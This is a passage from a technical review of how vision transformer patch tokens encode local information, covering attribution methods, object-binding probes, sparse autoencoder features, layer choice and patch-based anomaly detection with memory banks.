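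The reason is a freedom in the usual cross-entropy loss. If $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$ and $x$ is the frozen feature vector, adding the same vector $\Delta$ to every $w_c$ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta)\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+\Delta)\cdot x}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot x}}.$$

Adding $\Delta$ does change the attributions. Suppose a cat patch adds 3 to the "cat" score and a dog patch adds 3 to the "dog" score. If $\Delta$ makes the dog patch add another 5 to both scores, every prediction stays the same, but the dog patch now contributes more to the "cat" score (5) than the cat patch does (3). Gairola and colleagues constructed two classifiers that are equivalent in this way, with localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy removes this ambiguity because it evaluates each class separately. Attributing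 the difference between two class scores should also avoid the problem, because $\Delta$ cancels.

The gains were smaller and less consistent in vision transformers. With a transformer-specific method that combines relevance propagation with attention, localisation improved by 15.7 points for a label-trained ViT-B/16, 11.7 for DINO and 4.4 for MoCo v3. Localisation also improved by 0.4 to 4.8 points with attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices and normally doesn't use the classifier. The network was frozen, so its attention can't have changed. The two classifiers may have been tested on different images, and gains of that size are weak evidence of better localisation.

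### Tracing attribution through all layers

The obvious objection to Lappe and Giese is that the last layer is the wrong place to look. The information about an image in the registers and the CLS token originally came from its patches, so a method that traces the computation back through every layer could recover the path it took.

Attention rollout is the simplest such method. With $A_\ell$ as the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, it computes

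$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. The CLS token's row of the final $R$ is the map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that this is closer to how the network actually routes information than gradient-based methods are.

Rollout helps in the boat example. Suppose that in the earlier layer the register puts 0.9 of its attention on the water and 0.1 on the boat, while every other token attends only to itself. The boat then gets 0.10 directly and 0.35 × 0.05 through the register, or 0.12 in total. The water gets 0.025 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.18. Rollout correctly ranks the water first, but gives it only 56% of the weight on patches, although the water accounts for 87% of the score. Rollout underestimates the water's share because it ignores the value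 vectors.

Attention rollout also ignores the MLPs and gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) points out that this weight is inaccurate for DINOv2, which learns separate scales for what each layer adds. The error can build up quickly. Over 12 layers, the path through the residual connections alone gets a weight of $1/2^{12}$, about 0.0002, although Raghu and colleagues found that final patch tokens can still resemble their own patches more than any others. When the rows of the rollout matrix $R$ become nearly identical, every token gets nearly the same map, so the CLS token's map shows nothing specific to that token.

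Rollout performs badly in practice. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on a label-trained ViT-B/16. The brightest point of a rollout map fell inside the object's bounding box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention, scored 83%. Rollout maps were very stable under small changes to the image, but only because they were nearly flat.

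The same benchmark shows how hard it is to measure faithfulness. Faithfulness correlation, a standard score, measures whether removing random groups of pixels changes the output in line with their attributions. Average scores for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2, so the test can't distinguish good methods from bad ones at those settings.

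More complete methods include the parts that rollout leaves out. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) fixes the attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP gates at their values for the current image. Apart from constant terms, the network then becomes one large matrix acting on the pixels, and multiplying each pixel by its matrix entry gives an attribution. This attribution includes content that reaches the output through registers or the CLS token's residual connection. DAVE also averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, so it describes the network's typical behaviour near that image and may average out effects specific to the image itself.

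To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed the pixels with the lowest attributions first. If the attributions are right, the predicted probability should stay high until many pixels are gone, and it stayed highest with DAVE on two label-trained networks. For DINO, they report localisation scores, which conflict. Of four ViT-B networks, DINO had the largest share of DAVE's attribution inside the object's box (83.4%, compared with 78.6% to 82.4% for the label-trained ones). But it came last in a test of whether the point with the highest attribution was in the correct place (51.3%, compared with 60.2% to 65.8%). The way its classifier was trained could affect both scores, so they are weak evidence about DINO's objective.

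Relevance propagation still depends on choices about how to divide credit. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that earlier versions of the method left out the position embeddings. Including them improved results on one deletion test by an average of 4.0 points for label-trained DeiT networks, but made results on another slightly worse in half the cases. For DINOv3, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) had to treat the queries and keys as constants to keep the total relevance close to the original score. That choice gives patches no credit for influencing where other tokens attend, which could matter in the models where attention to registers varies most.

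All-layer attribution is therefore a reasonable answer in principle, but these faithfulness tests don't cover the large DINOv2 models that prompted it. A direct test would rank each image's patches by the last-layer map, by an all-layer method, and at random, then hide the top-ranked patches in the input and measure how much the giant model's CLS output changes. If the output changed much more under the all-layer ranking than under the other two, the all-layer method would have found patches that the output depends on but the map misses. Until someone runs that test, the last-layer map is best used only for the Small and Base models, where patch-only outputs match the full ones.

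## Reading the content of single patches

Researchers study what each patch token contains by using probes, comparisons with text, or sparse autoencoders. An attention map doesn't show this, though it suggests where the CLS token gathered its content. How much these methods reveal depends heavily on the pretraining objective and the layer.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

A patch of red paint doesn't show which of two identical red cars it belongs to. If its token records this, the token must have taken in some of its surroundings without becoming a summary of the whole image. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this information by probing pairs of tokens $x$ and $y$ from the same image:

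$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

A probe that only adds up contributions from two tokens can't tell whether their patches belong to the same object. Suppose one coordinate is +1 on every patch of the left car and −1 on every patch of the right car. The sum is +2 or −2 for two patches of the same car and 0 for patches of different cars, so no single threshold separates the cases. Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for the same car and −1 for different cars. A probe that multiplies in this way also resembles the query-key product in attention, so later layers could use the same information.

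The researchers trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of cluttered scenes with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows each network's best layer:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Best layer (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
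| DINOv2 giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Labels, Large | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3 | 0.13 |

The label-trained network and CLIP have this ability without being trained on a patch loss, so a patch loss is evidently not necessary for it. MAE, whose loss is computed entirely on patches, did worst. It scored 76.3%, slightly below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got from a baseline that applies a single threshold to the distance between two embeddings.

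DINOv2's lead over CLIP and the label-trained network is less certain. For networks with a smaller input size, the researchers enlarged each image and cut it into pieces to match DINOv2's grid of patches. Patches in different pieces could not exchange information through attention, which makes it harder for their tokens to encode that they belong to the same object. This doesn't explain why MAE did worse than CLIP, since both have the smaller input size.

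Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In DINOv2 Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance in the early layers and by individual object in the middle layers. In the late layers, it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. A linear probe for a patch's coordinates became much less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Only position distinguishes identical patches at the input, so losing it could explain why the probe merges the two identical cars.

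To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took the part of each token that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the image's patches. Overlap scores for outlining separate objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. They don't report shuffling an unrelated part of the same size, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself.

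### How far the information reaches

Patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the probe's average answer for two patches of one object at distance $d$ and fitted

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

In DINOv3 Large, on photographs from the COCO dataset, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches, and the floor $c$ was 0.43. At long range, the probe therefore gives "different" a slightly higher probability than "same", even when both patches show the same object. On ADE20K, accuracy for pairs from one object was 97.5% when the object covered two to four patches and 61.6% when it covered 64 or more.

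The floor seems to reflect the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs by distance or by object size. With simple cosine similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. A patch token is therefore a fairly good guide to which object its neighbourhood belongs to, but a poor guide to whether two distant patches show the same dog or two dogs.

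CLIP showed the same pattern, with $\lambda$ = 7.6 and $c$ = 0.42. MAE showed almost nothing to measure, because the probe ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair only 54% of the time, compared with 85% for CLIP. However, Singal tested only one layer per network, and MAE's best layer in Li and colleagues' study was very early.

### Is the information missing from MAE?

MAE's low scores could mean that its patch tokens lack information about objects, or that they hold it in a form that simple probes can't read. For example, information about position might obscure it. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, computed the principal components of patch tokens, which are the directions in which the tokens vary most. They then compared each component's response to photographs with its response to synthetic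 noise, because a component that responds the same way to both carries no information about the picture.

All six networks trained with a masked loss had at least two such components, which distinguished left from right and top from bottom. The original DINO and the label-trained DeiT III had none above the researchers' threshold. This fits the expectation, based on the gradients, that masked training preserves position. The components appeared even in DINOv3, which adds no position embeddings to its tokens, so the objective seems to matter more than how the network receives position.

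Removing these components takes one fixed matrix and no training. The researchers then labelled each patch in ADE20K by finding the most similar labelled patches. All the networks in the table are ViT-B:

| Network | Overlap, original tokens (%) | Overlap, position components removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| DINO | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| iBOT | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| DINOv2 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| DINOv3 | 43.8 | 44.6 |

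MAE gained less than a point and stayed far behind DINO, which has no patch loss. Position is therefore not the main reason object categories are hard to read from MAE's tokens. The tokens still distinguish regions, since MAE was nearly as good as DINO at separating the main object from the background without labels (71.1% overlap against 74.3% on one dataset).

There is better evidence that MAE encodes the class of the whole image but spreads that information across its tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that ordinary linear probes underrate masked models because no single token concentrates the relevant information. An attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch token before classifying, suits them better. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) likewise attributes the need for such probes to how masked models organise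 their tokens. In Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour accuracy for MAE was 47.8% from the average of its patch tokens but 60.6% when the patches voted separately, with more weight on confident ones. iBOT gained about as much from voting, so this spreading is not unique to MAE.

MAE's high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show what its frozen tokens contain, because fine-tuning changes the tokens. Together, the frozen tokens must contain a great deal about the objects, since a decoder can reconstruct much of the picture from them. But identifying the object from a single token would take more computation than a linear probe, a product of two tokens or a similarity search provides. Shrivastava and colleagues observed that single tokens cluster by class, which suggests that they contain some class information. A larger nonlinear probe on single MAE tokens would show how much.

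### Locality alignment

Networks with an image-level loss have a different weakness, because nothing requires a patch's final token to describe that patch. Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, add a short training stage to correct this. It uses the fact that a network's output changes when part of the image is missing, which reveals what that part contributed. The loss is

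$$L = \lVert h(m \odot g(x)) - f(m \odot x) \rVert^2$$

where $m$ is a random mask and $\odot$ means setting the hidden patches to a neutral value. The frozen original network $f$ processes the masked image. Its trainable copy $g$ processes the complete image, and only then does the method mask the copy's tokens. A small transformer $h$ has to predict the original network's tokens from the ones that remain.

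Suppose the token for a patch of sky in $g$ holds "aircraft". If the mask hides the aircraft but leaves the sky, the target comes from an image without the aircraft, so that information doesn't help. If the mask leaves the aircraft visible, the aircraft's own patches can supply the information. The loss therefore encourages each token to hold what its own patch contributes.

To test the tokens, Covert and colleagues predicted which COCO objects appear in each patch. For CLIP ViT-B, the stage raised average recall from 44.6% to 46.3%, and recall for objects anywhere in the image from 52.6% to 54.6%. It also helped SigLIP, MoCo v3, and all but the smallest of the label-trained networks. The stage used less than 1% of the pretraining compute of CLIP and SigLIP.

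These scores are weaker evidence about single patches than they seem, because the classifier was a two-layer transformer that could collect information from other patches. The aligned tokens may also be harder to read. When the researchers connected them to a language model through the usual small MLP, results got slightly worse. With $h$ as the connection, results improved on most benchmarks, especially those that test locating and counting objects. Alignment also removed CLIP's ability to match images with class names, so inspecting patches with text would require a different repair.

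### Why CLIP's patches match text poorly

CLIP can name the object in a photograph, yet comparing its final patch tokens with the text vectors for "dog" or "grass" produces poor segmentation maps. The reason is in the loss, which compares captions only with the image vector. If we leave out the residual connection, the MLP and layer norm, the match between an image and a text vector $t$ is

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,P v_i\Big)\cdot t = \sum_i a_i\,(P v_i \cdot t),$$

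where $a_i$ is the CLS token's attention weight on patch $i$, $v_i$ is that patch's value vector, and $P$ combines the matrices that lead to the space shared with text. Training therefore pushes the value vectors of attended patches towards matching the caption. A patch's own final token is a different mixture, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ plus its residual, and the loss never compares it with any text.

Attention collapse makes this worse. Suppose the dog patch's value vector maps to (1, 0), the text vector for "dog", and the grass patch's maps to (0, 1), the text vector for "grass". If both patches put 0.8 of their attention on the dog patch and 0.2 on the grass patch, both get the output (0.8, 0.2), and the method labels the grass patch "dog". Using the value vectors alone would label both patches correctly.

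The MaskCLIP method from *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) discards the queries and keys of the last attention layer and applies the value and output matrices to each patch separately. Each patch then takes the label of the text vector with the highest cosine similarity. The method requires no training. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes the change to the attention layer as widely adopted for evaluation. Discarding the queries and keys may also avoid some artifacts, since Darcet and colleagues found background spots in OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in its values.

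The maps are still noisy, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) notes. One reason is that each patch now receives no information from other patches in the last layer. Some later methods restore attention there but base it on the similarity of the patches' visual features, so each patch gathers content mainly from patches like itself. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that changing only the last layer leaves earlier mixing in place. Content that reached a patch in the middle layers is already in its value vector. *Zero-guidance Segmentation Using Zero Segment Labels* (2023) therefore restricts attention to a chosen segment in several layers and subtracts an estimate of the image-level content. Ma and colleagues improved results in OpenCLIP by blocking attention to the CLS token in every layer, which also suggests that the last layer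 is only part of the problem.

### Adding patch losses to caption training

Training the patch tokens is the more thorough fix. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) combines SigLIP's image-caption loss with a text decoder that reads all the patch tokens before pooling. The decoder writes captions and predicts the coordinates of the box that a phrase describes, which requires information about where things are. For the last 20% of training, *SigLIP 2* adds two self-distillation losses, one like DINO's on small crops and one like iBOT's with half the patches hidden. The patch loss has a quarter of the weight of the crop loss.

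SigLIP 2 is better than CLIP at dense tasks. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe for segmentation on ADE20K scores 45.4 on a 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 model and 39.0 on CLIP's Large model. The depth error is 0.466 for SigLIP 2 and 0.553 for CLIP. SigLIP 2 is still weak at labelling patches by text, scoring 15.6 on ADE20K, compared with 20.8 for TIPS, a similar model that used its patch loss more heavily. SigLIP 2 and CLIP also differ in data, size and the text decoder, so comparing them doesn't measure what the patch loss contributes.

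Cao and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained ViT-L networks on the same captioned images with CLIP's loss alone, with iBOT added, and with a version they call iBOT++. As in the gradient analysis, iBOT gives no direct gradient to the final tokens of visible patches. iBOT++ computes the same loss over all patches, hidden and visible:

| Training | Segmentation by linear probe, ADE20K | Segmentation by text, Pascal Context | Image class, from similar images (%) |
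|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7 | 4.3 | 73.5 |
| CLIP and iBOT | 41.3 | 8.0 | 77.2 |
| CLIP and iBOT++ | 42.8 | 22.9 | 78.7 |

These text scores already use the value vectors of the last layer, so MaskCLIP's fix was not enough for this CLIP model. Extending the loss to visible patches added only 1.5 points with a linear probe but 14.9 points with text. Object categories were evidently already readable from the patches, but not along the directions of the text vectors. The pattern held in a ViT-g with two CLS tokens, where iBOT alone lowered the text score from 18.2 to 16.4 and iBOT++ raised it to 28.2.

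The idea came from the unexpected finding that a TIPS network with 1.1 billion parameters scored 11.4 on a text-labelling test, while a smaller network trained to imitate it scored 33.5. Imitation used no masking, so its patch loss covered every visible patch. Hiding 75% of the patches during imitation lowered the score on ADE20K from 20.0 to 5.9. Starting the student from the teacher's weights lowered it to 2.4, probably because such a student already matches the teacher and has little to learn from the patch loss.

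Masking is still necessary when the teacher is an average of the student. In that setting, iBOT++ scored 13.6 with 75% of patches hidden and 1.0 with none hidden. Training every visible token seems to work best when the network must also infer missing content.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Some features that sparse autoencoders find in patch tokens are clearly not local. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and found features specific to registers that respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. Varma and colleagues also linked register features to high-level concepts. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, classification relied on "Elsewhere" detectors, which are active on patches outside an object when that object is in the picture, so a map of such a feature would be brightest away from the object. Segmentation relied more on features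 for object boundaries.

The same study found that positional information fits into two dimensions, which agrees well with the left-right and top-bottom components Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found by a different method. Position can also affect how an autoencoder trains, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shuffles the tokens before training to reduce this effect.

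In their test with shifted crops, Ro and colleagues found that 15% to 32% of the features in three CLIP models moved too much to count as local. They repeated the analysis on Base models with other objectives, removing one group of features at a time before training a linear probe for segmentation:

| Base model | All features | Moving features removed | Stable features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
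| DINOv2 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| DeiT III | 26.5 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

Under all three objectives, segmentation depends mostly on the stable features, as it did in CLIP. This is less surprising given that the stable group contains most of the features, so removing it takes away more of each token.

In DINOv2 Base, the autoencoder used an average of 7.3 features for high-norm tokens, compared with 29.4 for all tokens, and left only 0.1% of the variance in high-norm tokens unexplained. This fits the evidence that these tokens share a nearly fixed direction. But a few enormous coordinates can account for almost all the variance, so an autoencoder could score this well while missing the image-specific content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this kind of distortion, and its tests on DINOv2 Base include moving the activations to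 an added register, as Jiang and colleagues did.

### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

A named feature is useful for inspection only if it doesn't depend on the random seed used in training. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on the same DINOv2 tokens with different seeds, paired their features as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. The average was only about 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million tokens. The paper first interprets this as half of the features recurring and half being new, but the average would be the same if every pair had a similarity of about 0.5.

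The paper proposes building each feature from a mixture of real data points, which raised the score considerably. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both runs of the method started from the same set of features. High agreement between them at the end is therefore not evidence that the method makes training more stable.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 with ones that had random weights, using the images that most activated rare features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous and not always sharply different from random features. A convincing set of example images is therefore weak evidence on its own. A better test is to change a feature and check the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this by editing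 features for bird markings, which changed the predicted species as expected.

That study also reports qualitatively different features in CLIP and DINOv2, but the two models differed in training data as well as objective. *From Activation to Intervention* makes a fairer comparison between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using models of the same size with the same patch size, layer and autoencoder settings, but their training data also differed. A proper test of the objective would require training the encoders on the same images and including one trained with a masked-image objective.

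Differences between models can also come from the layer measured rather than the pretraining objective. In Ro and colleagues' shift test, the CLS token's attention to ordinary patches moved much further in the two caption-trained models (up to 3.75 patches, in SigLIP 2) than in DINOv2 or DeiT III (0.38). The caption-trained models look much less local by this measure, but the difference may come partly from depth, because the researchers used the last layer in those two models, the second-last in DINOv2 and the ninth of 12 in DeiT III.

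### Choosing a layer

Local information is often easier to read from patch tokens before the last layer, although people usually take them from the last. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, found that training on captions alone can produce strong features for detection, tracking and depth as well as classification, but that the best ones are in the middle of the network. The last layers of such a network turn its features into a single vector that matches a caption, much as the last layers of BEiT and SimMIM turn theirs into predictions for hidden patches.

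Using the output can substantially reduce performance. In the scores that Cao and colleagues collected, the largest standard Perception Encoder reached 41.5 on ADE20K with a linear probe. A version that Meta had further trained for spatial tasks reached 49.3, about the same as DINOv2.

The best layer also depends on the property. In DINOv2 Large, information about which object a patch belongs to peaked about three quarters of the way up, before position information faded and the representations of objects of the same class became similar. Layers 18 and 19 are therefore a good first choice for separating two dogs, while the last layers may be fine for labelling both as "dog". In MAE, same-object information peaked in the first few layers, although it was weak in every layer. For texture, Weng and colleagues' results suggest using a middle layer in large self-distilled models.

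A layer that works well for one model may not suit another, even in the same family. Among the few layers tested in each model, Singal found the same-object signal strongest at an early layer in DINOv3 Large (layer 6) and a late one in DINOv2 Large (layer 18). It is safer to train a small probe for the property of interest at every layer and compare the results on held-out images.

Patch tokens from earlier layers are harder to interpret, whether by comparing them with text or by using sparse autoencoders. Text vectors share a space only with the network's final output, so comparing a middle-layer token with text requires an extra trained mapping. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between sparse autoencoders trained separately on DINOv2 and tested whether removing either feature in a pair had the same effect on the output. The share of pairs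 that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A middle layer may offer more local detail, but conclusions about what a feature does there are less likely to hold for another autoencoder.

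## Monitoring image regions with patch features

A region monitor runs on the patch tokens of a frozen encoder and flags parts of an image that are unusual or match a concept of concern. A factory might use one to find scratches on metal parts, and a driving system to find unfamiliar objects on the road. Many region monitors compare whole tokens by distance, so they can't learn to ignore useless coordinates as a linear probe can.

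### Scoring a patch against a memory bank

A common design stores patch tokens from normal images in a memory bank and flags new patches that resemble none of them. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, a well-known version that uses a convolutional network trained with labels. It takes features from the middle of the network because the last layers are too specialised for ImageNet's classes. A typical bank has about 200,000 vectors for 200 to 300 images, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), so PatchCore keeps only a subset, chosen so that every discarded vector is close to one it keeps.

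Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, used DINOv2 instead. For a bank $M$, the score of a new patch token $z$ is its cosine distance to the nearest stored token:

$$d(z) = \min_{m \in M}\left(1 - \frac{z \cdot m}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}\right)$$

The score of the whole image is the average of its highest 1% of patch scores.

Suppose a bank for metal plates holds four tokens, and a new image has a plain patch with the token (0.96, 0.28) and a scratched patch with the token (0.6, −0.8). All these tokens have length one, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product:

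| Stored token | Similarity to plain patch | Similarity to scratched patch |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.28 | −0.80 |

The plain patch scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the scratched patch scores 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the scratched patch.

The monitor looks for a known concept by storing examples of it and flagging patches whose features are close to theirs. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses nearest neighbours this way to label regions from DINOv3 features.

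Damm and colleagues tested the small DINOv2 model on MVTec-AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of product and material. They measured image-level AUROC, the chance that a defective image scores higher than a normal one, which is 50% for guessing. It was 96.6% with one normal image per category and 99.5% with all the normal images. Over the same change, per-region overlap (PRO), which measures how much of each defective region the detector finds while false alarms are limited, rose from 92.7% to 95.0%.

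A monitor with a small reference bank can fail even if its patch tokens are good. The screws in MVTec-AD appear at many angles, and adding rotated copies of the one reference image raised AUROC for screws from 65.6% to 89.2%. When the reference image of a capsule didn't show its printed text, the monitor flagged the text on normal capsules.

### Encoders compared on anomaly localisation

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compares many pretraining objectives using Dinomaly, a detector without a memory bank. Dinomaly uses a decoder trained to reconstruct the encoder's tokens on normal images, and flags patches that the decoder reconstructs badly. The table shows results for ViT-B encoders on MVTec-AD with 224 × 224 images. Average precision is high when the detector ranks defective pixels above normal ones.

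| Pretraining | Image-level AUROC (%) | Pixel average precision (%) | PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (DeiT) | 97.7 | 62.6 | 90.0 |
| MAE | 97.3 | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 98.7 | 63.4 | 91.1 |
| DINO | 99.2 | 64.2 | 92.0 |
| iBOT | 99.3 | 64.0 | 91.7 |
| DINOv2 | 99.3 | 62.3 | 92.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 99.3 | 63.0 | 92.6 |

MAE was worst at detecting defective images, but it located defects better than the label-trained network and had higher average precision than DINOv2. This fits the evidence that masked training keeps tokens local. But the differences in localisation are small, and the trained decoder may compensate for weaknesses that would hurt a memory bank. DINOv2 also has smaller patches, which give it a finer grid.

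The same study recommends choosing an encoder by its ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, which it reports is strongly correlated with anomaly detection performance ($R^2$ = 0.91). But probe accuracy is a poor guide for localisation. Across the eight encoders with a reported probe accuracy at this image size, its correlation with pixel average precision is slightly negative (about −0.2).

Training on captions seems to hurt localisation much more. Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, pasted artificial defects into normal images and trained a small transformer to turn the resulting tokens back into the original ones. At test time, a patch's score is how far this transformer moves its token. With one normal image per category, the results on MVTec-AD were:

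| Encoder | Image-level AUROC (%) | PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 96.1 | 92.8 |
| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| DINO | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| CLIP | 79.0 | 70.9 |

SigLIP was almost as good as DINO at detecting that an image had a defect, but its PRO was nearly 17 points lower. We would expect this if SigLIP's patch tokens encode the presence of a defect without being tied to its location.

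CLIP did better in *TMUAD* (2025), which used a memory bank of patch features. The image-level AUROC on MVTec-AD was 98.7% with CLIP, 97.2% with DINOv2 and 98.9% with both. These scores are consistent with the weak localisation, because a detector can give a defective image a high score while highlighting the wrong patch.

DINOv3's advantage over DINOv2 depends on the detector. In Dinomaly2, an improved version of Dinomaly, DINOv3 Base had higher average precision than DINOv2 (71.9% against 69.8%) but slightly lower PRO (94.9% against 95.2%). *SubspaceAD* (2026) replaces the memory bank with a low-dimensional subspace fitted to normal tokens, and flags patches that fit it badly. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did worse overall than the giant DINOv2 model, especially at localisation. *Flownomaly* (2026) also found no improvement from DINOv3. Better segmentation scores alone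 therefore don't justify switching encoders for anomaly detection.

The choice of layer also matters for Zhai and colleagues' detector. Layer 10 of DINOv3's 12 layers worked best overall, and the last layer was worse at both detection and localisation.

Out-of-distribution segmentation, which means outlining objects that belong to none of a model's known classes, provides weaker evidence about the effects of pretraining objectives. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks complete methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images. The paper's own training-free method reached an average precision of 50.0% and flagged 61.6% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. The best method, which requires training, reached an average precision of 95.2% and flagged 2.1% of normal pixels at the same detection rate. The methods differ in too many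 ways for the ranking to show what pretraining contributed.

### High-variance coordinates in MAE

A few high-variance coordinates can make distances between tokens almost useless. Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, gave each patch in street scenes the label of the nearest patch in 72 labelled images. MAE's overlap score was only 0.058, although a linear probe on its tokens did nearly as well as one on DINO's. A small number of MAE's 768 coordinates varied far more than the rest. Removing the ten most variable raised the score to 0.170, and removing 200 raised it to 0.295, without hurting the linear probe.

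In the metal plate example, adding a third coordinate unrelated to scratches can make the monitor flag the plain patch before the scratched one. Suppose this coordinate is −3 for the first two stored tokens and 3 for the other two. If it is 3 for the scratched patch, the nearest stored token is now (0.6, 0.8, 3) and the patch's score falls from 0.40 to 0.13. If it is 0 for the plain patch, that patch's score rises from 0.04 to 0.70.

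Vanyan and colleagues then tested what the 200 coordinates contain. Setting them to zero made MAE's decoder reconstruct images less accurately, so they hold some pixel detail. They don't seem to add image-level information, because a regression on one central patch token predicted how much of the image was road, building or vegetation about equally well with them ($R^2$ = 0.676) and without (0.672). They also don't seem to mainly encode position. Removing position from MAE's tokens helped far less in Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues' tests than removing the coordinates did in Vanyan and colleagues' tests, though the datasets differed.

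At least 192 of the 200 coordinates were the same in street scenes and in two other datasets, one of them satellite images, so an engineer could probably identify them once and reuse the list. Rescaling all coordinates to a similar variance helped MAE almost as much as removing the 200. For SimMIM, rescaling improved the nearest-neighbour search but made the linear probe much worse. Removing the 200 coordinates did not improve results for DINO, DINOv2 or a network trained with labels.

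Unlike high-norm tokens, the high-variance coordinates affect every patch. Removing these coordinates should help a monitor that looks for kinds of object. It is riskier when the monitor looks for faint scratches or changes in texture, because the discarded pixel detail may be needed to detect them. Vanyan and colleagues did not test this on defects.

### High-norm tokens and patches that have grown alike

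High-norm tokens could cause a monitor that uses a memory bank to miss a defect. These tokens all point in nearly the same direction, so if a defective patch's token becomes high-norm, it would closely match a high-norm token stored from a normal image. If the bank contains no high-norm tokens, the monitor may instead flag a normal background patch whose token is high-norm. The risk is greatest for small marks on plain surfaces.

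This failure is inferred. In Dinomaly at the higher resolution, DINOv2 Base had almost the same PRO without registers (94.83%) as with them (94.79%), but high-norm tokens are much less of a problem in that model than in larger ones. A better test would be to run the giant model on the same defects with and without registers, which Jiang and colleagues' test-time register would make possible without retraining.

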